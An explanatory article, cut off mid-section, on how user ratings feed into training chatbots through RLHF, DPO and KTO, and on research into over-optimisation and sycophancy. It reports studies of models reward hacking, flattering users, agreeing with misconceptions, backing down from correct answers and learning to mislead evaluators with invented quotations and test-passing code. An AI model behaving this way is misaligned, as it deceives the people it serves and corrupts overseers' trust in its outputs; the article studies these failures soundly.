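# Does user feedback such as thumbs-up ratings make language models better or worse?

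## How a user's rating can change a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies build chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini by training a model on a very large body of text and then training it further to behave as an assistant. Users can mark an answer as good or bad, usually with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the companies keep these marks. A *user rating* is any explicit judgement of an answer, such as a thumb, a star score or a heart. The wider term *user signal* also covers anything else a company treats as a sign of whether the user is satisfied, such as writing back, asking for a new answer, or keeping code that the model wrote.

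The older source of judgements is the *annotator*, a person whom a company pays to judge answers by written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators do not represent a chatbot's users well, because users' goals and values differ from those in the guidelines. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the practical argument that simple good-or-bad marks cost less than careful comparisons and arrive faster and in greater number. The opposing worry is that people can like wrong answers, so a model trained on what people like may come to give more wrong answers.

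### What happens to a thumbs-up

Rating a response does not immediately change the model. A model's output depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and these stay fixed while people chat. The company collects the ratings, may filter them, and may then use them to train a later version. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists improvement after deployment as a separate stage from the training before a release. New versions can follow one another quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in roughly the first year after its launch in May 2024.

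All three companies reserve the right to use ratings in developing their models, and users who rate a response often share more than they may expect. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, individual users can opt out of training, but if they later rate a response, the company can still train on the entire conversation around it. OpenAI excludes business customers by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets similar terms for consumers. When they give feedback, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity, and may use the material for research and training. Until 28 August 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on users' conversations only if they submitted feedback, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*,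 if users who have turned off activity saving send feedback, Google collects it together with their last 24 hours of chats. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google may use it to develop "machine-learning technologies". Google keeps what the reviewers have read for up to three years.

These permissions don't describe the training itself. A thumbs-down might become a number used to train the next model, or it might only flag a conversation for an employee to read. In one case, the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal.

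### The training pipeline

The usual way to change a model using human judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its three phases.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. The resulting model can hold a conversation, and later stages start from it.

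Next comes the collection of judgements. The starting model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict such choices. It is often a copy of the starting model with a new final layer, so that it puts out a single number where the original put out text. Call that number r. The link between r and the annotator's choice is a formula from 1952 that bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

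P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A and B score the same, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by one point, its chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(preferred answer beats the other), averaged over all the pairs.

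The last phase is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A penalty holds the process back:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical. Engineers set β, which controls how heavily the algorithm penalizes drift. Suppose the new model has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the algorithm subtracts 0.3 from that answer's reward, and the change is worthwhile only if the answer scored at least that much better than the alternatives. Rafailov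 and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse into producing only a handful of high-scoring replies.

A thumb does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, because it concerns one answer and not two. The natural replacement is a classifier that estimates p, the probability that a given answer in a given conversation earns a thumbs-up. Its training loss is the *binary cross-entropy*:

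loss = −[ s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p) ]

Here s is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. If the classifier predicts 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a thumbs-up and 2.30 for a thumbs-down, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Han and colleagues trained their reward model with this loss, using heart reactions in place of thumbs. The trained classifier's output can then replace r in the reinforcement-learning phase, with the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

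### Why thumbs teach less than pairs

Annotators judge every pair of responses they are given, but users leave most messages unrated. In the traffic that Han and colleagues studied, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The researchers labeled every other message 0, whether the user disliked it, found it fine and moved on, or never finished reading it. They then raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% of a million training examples so that the classifier had enough positive cases. This was sensible, but it means that the classifier's raw output overstates how often users react.

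Users decide whether to react and which responses to react to. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in conversations that treat the chatbot as a companion, in recommendations and in personal writing. A reward model trained on such data gets many examples of what pleases people in an affectionate chat and very few involving tasks such as spreadsheet formulas, but it will still score answers about spreadsheets. Some users also give deliberately misleading ratings, which is rarely a problem with a small team of paid annotators.

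The missing comparison may matter most. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so anything that belongs to the prompt (an easy question, a cheerful user, a pleasant subject) adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. A single thumbs rating has no second score to cancel these effects. If people who ask for birthday poems rate more generously than people with tax questions, much of what the classifier learns will be that birthday poems get good ratings. That alone would be harmless, since every answer to a given prompt gets the same bonus. It becomes harmful when a feature of the answer is correlated with the type of prompt. Warm phrases are more common in birthday conversations, so the classifier can learn to give them a high score in any conversation, and reinforcement learning will then carry them over into tax advice.

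Companies can get comparisons from users by showing them two answers to the same prompt side by side, though the comparisons still come only from users who bother to choose. OpenAI includes such choices among the measures in its A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare what they do.

### Training without a reward model

Reinforcement learning is slow and can be unstable. Two widely used methods avoid it and don't need a separate reward model. Both are forms of *preference optimisation*, which means any training that makes a model more likely to give answers people prefer.

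*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. For any reward r, the best model under the objective above gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The reward can therefore be calculated from the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the starting model's, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels, and the Bradley–Terry formula can use the language model's own probabilities instead of an outside score. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and adjusts the model most on pairs that it currently ranks the wrong way round. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and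 colleagues found DPO at least as effective as conventional RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and conducting dialogue.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), developed by Ethayarajh and colleagues, is the closest fit to thumbs ratings because it learns from good or bad marks on single answers. It is named after two psychologists who showed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. For each answer, KTO measures how much more probable the new model makes it than the starting model did. It compares this with a reference point, which is an estimate of how far the model has drifted in general. Training rewards the model for moving answers marked good above that reference point and answers marked bad below it. Crudely making every answer more probable achieves nothing because the reference point rises too, so the model has to learn what sets the good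 answers apart.

The value of a gain also levels off as the gain grows. Answers that the model already rates extremely high or low have almost no further effect on training, so KTO tends to ignore a mislabelled example that contradicts the rest of the data. For the same reason, it can ignore examples that are correct but hard, as Ethayarajh and colleagues concede.

KTO matched or beat DPO in tests on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples and kept all the bad ones, and KTO still did better than DPO. Feedback buttons tend to produce similarly lopsided data. When there are ten bad marks for every good one, the researchers advise giving each good mark 10 to 15 times as much weight. But the experiments used public research datasets, and mostly split existing pairs into one "good" and one "bad" answer.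 One test kept a single answer per prompt, which is closer to real thumbs ratings, and KTO still did better. The results show that single marks can carry enough information, but it remains unclear whether users' marks do, because none of the experiments reproduced the self-selection of people who press a button in a live product.

### Several signals at once

No large company trains a chatbot on ratings alone. OpenAI says it uses reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

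The weight given to user approval can determine which answer earns the higher reward. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the total is the main score plus w times the approval score, the flattering answer earns the higher total when w is above 0.25.

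| Weight w on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

The flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than the candid one on the main signal but 0.4 higher on approval, so it scores higher overall when w exceeds 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. Telling users what they want to hear at the cost of truth or sound advice is called *sycophancy*. The formula behind DPO gives the size of the effect on the model. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal trained model writes the candid answer 2.7 times as often as the flattering one when w is 0, and equally often when w is 0.25. When w is 0.5, it writes the flattering answer 2.7 times as often as the candid one.

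When approval has a weight of 0.5, the main signal still has a weight of 1, twice as much. The flattering answer still wins because the two answers differ much more in approval than in main score. You therefore can't tell much from the weights alone about which signal has more influence. Han and colleagues kept the weights of helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each signal had its own set of prompts, and the weights set how much each signal counted in the combined training, rather than being used to add up three scores for every answer.

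### When the score rises and the quality falls

Even a well-chosen score is an imperfect measure of quality. If a model is trained too hard on it, the score keeps rising while the quality falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this effect carefully in language models, and later work still builds on its experimental design.

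Cost had been the obstacle, because tracking true quality through a long training run takes a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for an earlier project, and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores along the way.

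They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without the drift penalty in most runs. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the language model alone: it writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Drift came out as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score R followed two simple curves, where a and b are constants fitted to the data:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

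reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at a/b. Pushing twice as far as the best point therefore erases the entire gain, and pushing further makes the answers worse than those of the untouched model. The team chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning bends more slowly but also turns down eventually.

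Quality rises at first and then falls, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to features that go along with quality only within a certain range. Length is one example. Among the answers that the labels cover, longer ones may well be better because they explain more, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher. Early in training this helps, because answers that were too short grow to a useful length. Later the answers become longer than any in the training data, and their scores keep rising even though the added text is padding. Raising the score through such a feature without giving a better answer is commonly called *reward hacking*. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline under ordinary assumptions. If the score is the true quality plus well-behaved noise, the answers chosen for their high scores will be less good than those scores indicate, but a higher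 score will still mean a better answer on average.

Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were scarcely better than chance. In these runs, the drift penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better quality for the same amount of drift, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings. They also worked out what should happen if a company splits the same total drift into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh judgements before each. If the constants stay the same from round to round, the final gold score for reinforcement learning rises by b × d × log k. This is a reason to collect new ratings with every version, but the team did not test the formula.

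The original work left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) addressed this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* with a larger version of the experiment, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain that optimisation could reach grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. Their theory also implies that the drift the data can support should grow in proportion to the logarithm itself, and that training beyond that point risks over-optimisation. They too used a model in place of human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model on the proxy's scores.

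The growth pattern persisted when enough noise was added that a third of the labels differed from the gold model's. This is encouraging for anyone who works with careless ratings, but the errors in the experiment were random and most frequent where two answers were nearly equal, so they averaged out. A liking for flattery that many users share would not average out, and more ratings would only train the reward model to reproduce it more exactly.

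Aouad and colleagues note that Rafailov and other researchers reported in 2024 that direct methods, which don't use a reward model, show the same rise and fall.

### Three meanings of quality

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design could measure the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. This limit matters a great deal for user ratings, where the second gap can be wide because "a better answer" may mean any of three things.

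*Approval* is whether users like an answer, as shown by their ratings or by their choice between two answers. *Engagement* is how many users come back and how much they use the product. *Factual correctness* is whether the answer is true or works, judged against a source, a test or an expert. Suppose someone asks whether a home office is tax-deductible, and the model wrongly says yes in a friendly tone. The user presses the thumbs-up, so approval rises, and if the friendly tone brings the user back the next day, engagement rises too. When the tax office points out the mistake months later, the user doesn't go back to change the rating.

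Approval and engagement are often correlated. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts or thumbs-up were somewhat more likely to remain active in their second week. Both reflect satisfaction, and neither involves checking whether an answer is correct. The A/B tests that OpenAI described in 2025 also measured approval and engagement, using thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. OpenAI used separate test sets for skills such as mathematics and coding.

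Which of the three a model is trained toward depends on where the labels come from, not on the training method. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO but gets its labels from running the code rather than from people's opinions of it. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make a model's answers more factual. Code and factual claims can be checked, but advice on a quarrel or a cover letter has no comparable test, so a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down may be the only label the company has.

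## What people reward when they judge answers, and what that does to accuracy

When nobody can test whether an answer is right, a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings depends on users to reward accuracy. Users do this to some extent, since people tend to prefer true answers to false ones, other things being equal. But they also prefer answers that agree with them and answers that sound confident, and training can turn users' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model.

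### Which features win

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took apart a set of human choices that Anthropic had collected for training reward models. They drew 15,000 pairs of answers in which a person had picked the better one. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features: which was more truthful, friendlier, more concise or more authoritative, which agreed better with the views of the person asking, and so on. From these labels the researchers predicted the human choices with a logistic regression:

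P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference between the two scores split into named features. On pairs left out of the fitting, the regression predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

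Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed other features, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some of these re-runs. People also tended to prefer the more truthful answer, but GPT-4 judged which answer that was, so the estimated weight on truth is rough. Even the largest effects changed an answer's chance of being preferred by only about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

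A six-point bias toward answers that agree with the user can be too small to notice in any one rating and still become obvious in the trained model. A 56 to 44 preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. By the formula behind DPO, with β at 0.1, a model that started out writing both answers equally often would, at the optimum, write the agreeing one about 11 times as often (exp(2.4)). Real training stops short of that optimum, and a false answer that agrees with the user also loses any reward for truthfulness.

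### True corrections against persuasive agreement

A regression shows only average effects, so Sharma and colleagues also compared truthful replies directly with agreeable ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that humans use ten percent of their brain, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how probable Claude 2 rated each one. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The candidate replies were a bare correction, a correction that explained the mistake, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as persuasive as possible, the team generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

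For 95% of the misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The explanation evidently accounted for much of the difference, so a true answer can easily lose if it looks thin.

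Crowd-workers then compared the explained corrections with the agreeing replies. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The experiment may understate the appeal of agreement, because the judges did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a real user who does has an extra reason to enjoy hearing them confirmed. It may also overstate that appeal, because the agreeing replies were the best of thousands, and an ordinary chatbot's mistakes will be less polished. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well a persuasive falsehood can compete with a correction than of how often chatbots produce one.

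The Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the language model became more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. Some of this sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model was not its only source, but training with the reward model did not remove it.

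### Flattery in personal advice

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive the answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) did ask people how they perceived them.

They first measured how readily 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approve of what users have done or plan to do. Of the 11,587 prompts, about 3,000 were requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where posters describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and readers had judged that the poster behaved badly in every one of these cases. The rest were statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as lying about having sent documents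 or forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit quarrels and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

The human approval rate for the quarrels is zero because the team selected only posts with a verdict against the poster. For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the measure counts only answers that plainly approve or disapprove. For a typical model, only 885 of the answers to 3,027 advice requests were counted. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern, but the 49% is best read as how much the models lean toward approval when they take a side.

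Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States tested how flattery affects people. In two, participants imagined being a poster whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with a modified GPT-4o. Across the three experiments, participants who got flattering replies rated themselves 62%, 43% and 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, with the smallest effects in the live chat. Yet they rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

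*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint covering two of the three experiments, gives the sizes of these rating effects. Participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality and 6% to 9% higher on measures of trust, and their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. In the live chat, the quality difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

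That difference may partly reflect dislike of the comparison model, which had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" throughout the eight rounds of live chat. A model that weighed both sides fairly might have scored closer to the flattering one. Participants who said they wanted to return also might not have done so. These caveats do less to explain why participants described the flattering model as objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. If users can't tell that an answer is flattering them, the company can't detect the flattery from their ratings.

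### Thumbs in real conversations

Anthropic has evidence from thumbs ratings given by real users rather than participants in an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that might make people less able to run their own lives by distorting their picture of reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to express their own values. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a user's partner or relative "toxic", or wrote romantic messages word for word as the user kept returning for the next line over 50 to 100 exchanges.

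Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers examined user ratings in a separate set of conversations, which users had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline.

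This is the most direct evidence of what users reward with thumbs ratings in a live product, but it compares different conversations, not different answers to the same message. Someone who confides in a chatbot for hours may be fond of it and rate everything generously, as with the birthday poems in the earlier example. A further test partly addresses this problem by using artificial prompts and a reward model instead of real users. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, sometimes preferred the riskier response.

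Users also rate answers before some of the harm becomes apparent. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found users who had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The share of risky conversations in the feedback data seems to have risen over the year, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular version of Claude, because the mix of people who send feedback may have changed.

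### When a wrong answer earns more thumbs

How many users have to notice a mistake before ratings punish it? Take an invented case. A correct answer gets a thumbs-up from 60% of the people who rate it. A confident wrong answer gets one from 70% of those who cannot check it, but from only 10% of those who can. If a share q of the raters can check, the wrong answer's approval is

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.7 − 0.6q

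This is above 0.6 whenever q is below one sixth. So the wrong answer wins if fewer than one user in six can check it, even though almost everyone who does check it rejects it.

| Share of raters who can check | Thumbs-up for the wrong answer | Wrong answers per correct one after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 67% | 2.0 |
| One in six | 60% | 1.0 |
| Half | 40% | 0.14 |

The last column uses the thumbs-up rate as the reward. It assumes ideal training with β = 0.1, starting from a model that wrote both answers equally often.

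The threshold depends heavily on how people feel about the correct answer. If the correct answer is unwelcome and its approval drops from 60% to 45%, the wrong answer wins until more than two users in five can check. If the correct answer is well explained and earns 68%, it takes only one user in thirty who can check to keep the wrong answer from winning. This arithmetic accounts for the difference that an explanation made in the contest over misconceptions.

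The effect on accuracy depends on what share of the people who rate answers have checked them. There is reason to expect that share to be small, since people mostly ask questions because they don't know the answer. A programmer can run the code and a cook can taste the soup, but someone who asks about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease usually has to take the answer on trust.

### Training on judgements made in a hurry

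*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more correct or merely more convincing. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from a coding benchmark. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, of which there were 34 on average.

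The team trained models of 7 billion parameters with ordinary reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other, which is the closest to user ratings, learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter their own prompts, see answers from two models and say which is better. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. They had noticed that their evaluators checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude substitute agreed with the human verdicts nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

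People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
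|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three setups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so greater accuracy cannot explain the change. The model's wrong answers had become harder to catch. In one setup, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

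The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. On the reading task, the untrained model often started by defending one answer and ended up with the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented or picked selectively looked more relevant. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. On the programming task, the trained model's code was more tangled and harder to read, but it avoided the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. One of its programs passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

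Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since 76% of the evaluators made more errors after the model was trained with the Chatbot Arena reward than before.

The experiment tested only small, older models on two tasks, and a longer time limit might have helped the evaluators. But most people who rate a chatbot's answer aren't paid a bonus for judging correctly and have no reason to spend three minutes on it. Training on approval did not make these models less accurate, but it did make approval useless as a sign of accuracy. A company that looked only at the ratings would have thought the models were steadily improving.

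### Gains in truthfulness, losses elsewhere

Other models did become more truthful with human feedback. The best-known is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on *TruthfulQA* about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it was based on. The test consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. InstructGPT still made up facts and could fail to notice when an instruction rested on a false premise.

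This result does not contradict Wen and colleagues' findings. The comparison was with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text and would readily continue a popular myth, so it left a lot of room for easy improvement. The result also reflects all of InstructGPT's further training, including the stage in which the model imitates good answers, not just preference judgements. And the experiments on over-optimisation found that quality can rise for some time before it starts to fall. A doubling on one test in 2022 shows that human feedback can make a model more truthful, but not that more feedback will keep doing so.

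In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) examined toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy in models trained on general-purpose preference data. Preference training did not automatically make the models more trustworthy, and it often had the opposite effect. General preference data mixes together everything people happen to like, so there is no particular reason to expect all five to improve together.

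*Calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its record, can get worse while accuracy holds steady. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that calibration got worse in post-training, the further training that turns the raw model into an assistant. The formula behind DPO suggests one way this can happen. Suppose the starting model gives its first choice a probability of 70% and the other option 30%, and its first choice is right on about 70% of such questions. If raters favour the more popular-sounding option by 0.1 points of reward, and that option is the model's first choice, training with β at 0.1 multiplies its odds by 2.7 and raises its probability to 86%. The model still picks the same option and is still right about 70% of the time, so its confidence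 is now too high.

More recent open models have a similar problem. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested two of them, based on Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2, after DPO alone and after each of three corrections. Both models were worst calibrated after DPO alone. One of the corrections, temperature scaling, rescales the model's probabilities with a single number and adds no knowledge, which suggests that some of the damage is shallow. Post-training does not always leave a model badly calibrated. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its chosen answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were correct, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. The test did not include GPT-4 before post-training, so it does not show how much post-training had worsened its calibration.

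Users mostly see a model's words, not its probabilities, and they notice whether it stands by a correct answer. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 were bad at this. When a user replied that the answer didn't seem right and asked if the model was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 did so on 42%. The evidence on the cause is more complicated than the usual explanation, which is preference training.

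Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tracked sycophancy through 13 saved versions of models from five families, from the raw model through imitation training and preference optimisation to release, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. In one kind, a model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. This was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version after post-training. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of these later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

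So post-training introduces this habit of backing down, but preference training is only one part of post-training. A model trained to imitate polite assistants may learn to apologise before any ratings are used. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning started, which fits this explanation. Removing thumbs ratings from the training data would probably not remove sycophancy, though ratings that favour agreement provide no incentive to correct it.

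### Scoring correctness on its own

One remedy is to reward correctness separately wherever it can be checked. Wen and colleagues ran a version of this as a control, repeating the training but rewarding the model only when it answered the reading question correctly or its program passed all the benchmark's tests. This time correctness improved, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less than it had under approval-based rewards.

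Human approval, though, rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model had learned to pick the right option but had not been rewarded for explaining its choice well, so evaluators often found its argument weak and marked themselves unsure. Results were better on programming, and evaluators' confidence came to match the facts more closely. A company that judged these models by ratings alone might well have rejected the more accurate ones. This is one good reason to keep both kinds of reward, since a correct answer is of limited use to people who don't believe it.

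The check also has to reject wrong answers reliably. In the worst case of the invented example, no user can check the answer, and the wrong answer gets 70% approval while the correct one gets 60%. Suppose every answer that passes an automatic check earns a bonus c. If all correct answers pass and no wrong ones do, any c above 0.1 puts the correct answer ahead. If a share e of wrong answers also passes, the correct answer's advantage from the bonus shrinks to c × (1 − e), so c has to exceed 0.1 / (1 − e). That threshold is 0.2 if half the wrong answers pass, and 1 if nine in ten do, which is the entire range of the approval score. Wen and colleagues' two programming runs differed in just this respect. The reward based on the two easiest tests trained the model to write programs that looked right, while the reward based on the full set of tests made it better at programming.

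A better scorer can pick a truthful reply only if the model writes one. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used different scorers to pick the best reply. The Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic reply for about 75% of the misconceptions. An ideal scorer, which always picks a truthful reply if there is one, still picked a sycophantic reply for about 25%, because the model had written no truthful replies to those misconceptions.

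A bonus for correctness also doesn't help with questions that have no checkable answer, such as whether to apologise to a sister. Any encouragement to be candid on those questions has to come from another source, such as written rules for the model's behaviour or trained annotators who judge the advice but aren't the people it flatters.

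## Careless and hostile raters in the BlenderBot chatbots and in experiments with wrong labels

Paid annotators make mistakes, but ordinary users give wrong ratings for more reasons. They press the wrong button, rate answers they haven't read, or give false ratings for amusement. The harm depends on the number of errors, but even more on whether they cancel out.

### Random error and one-sided error

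Suppose 70% of users think answer A is better than answer B. If each user has a 25% chance of pressing the wrong button, A gets 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60% of the votes. A is still ahead, but its lead over an even split has halved from 20 points to 10. If users flip a share e of their judgements at random, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and so is the gap between two answers' thumbs-up rates.

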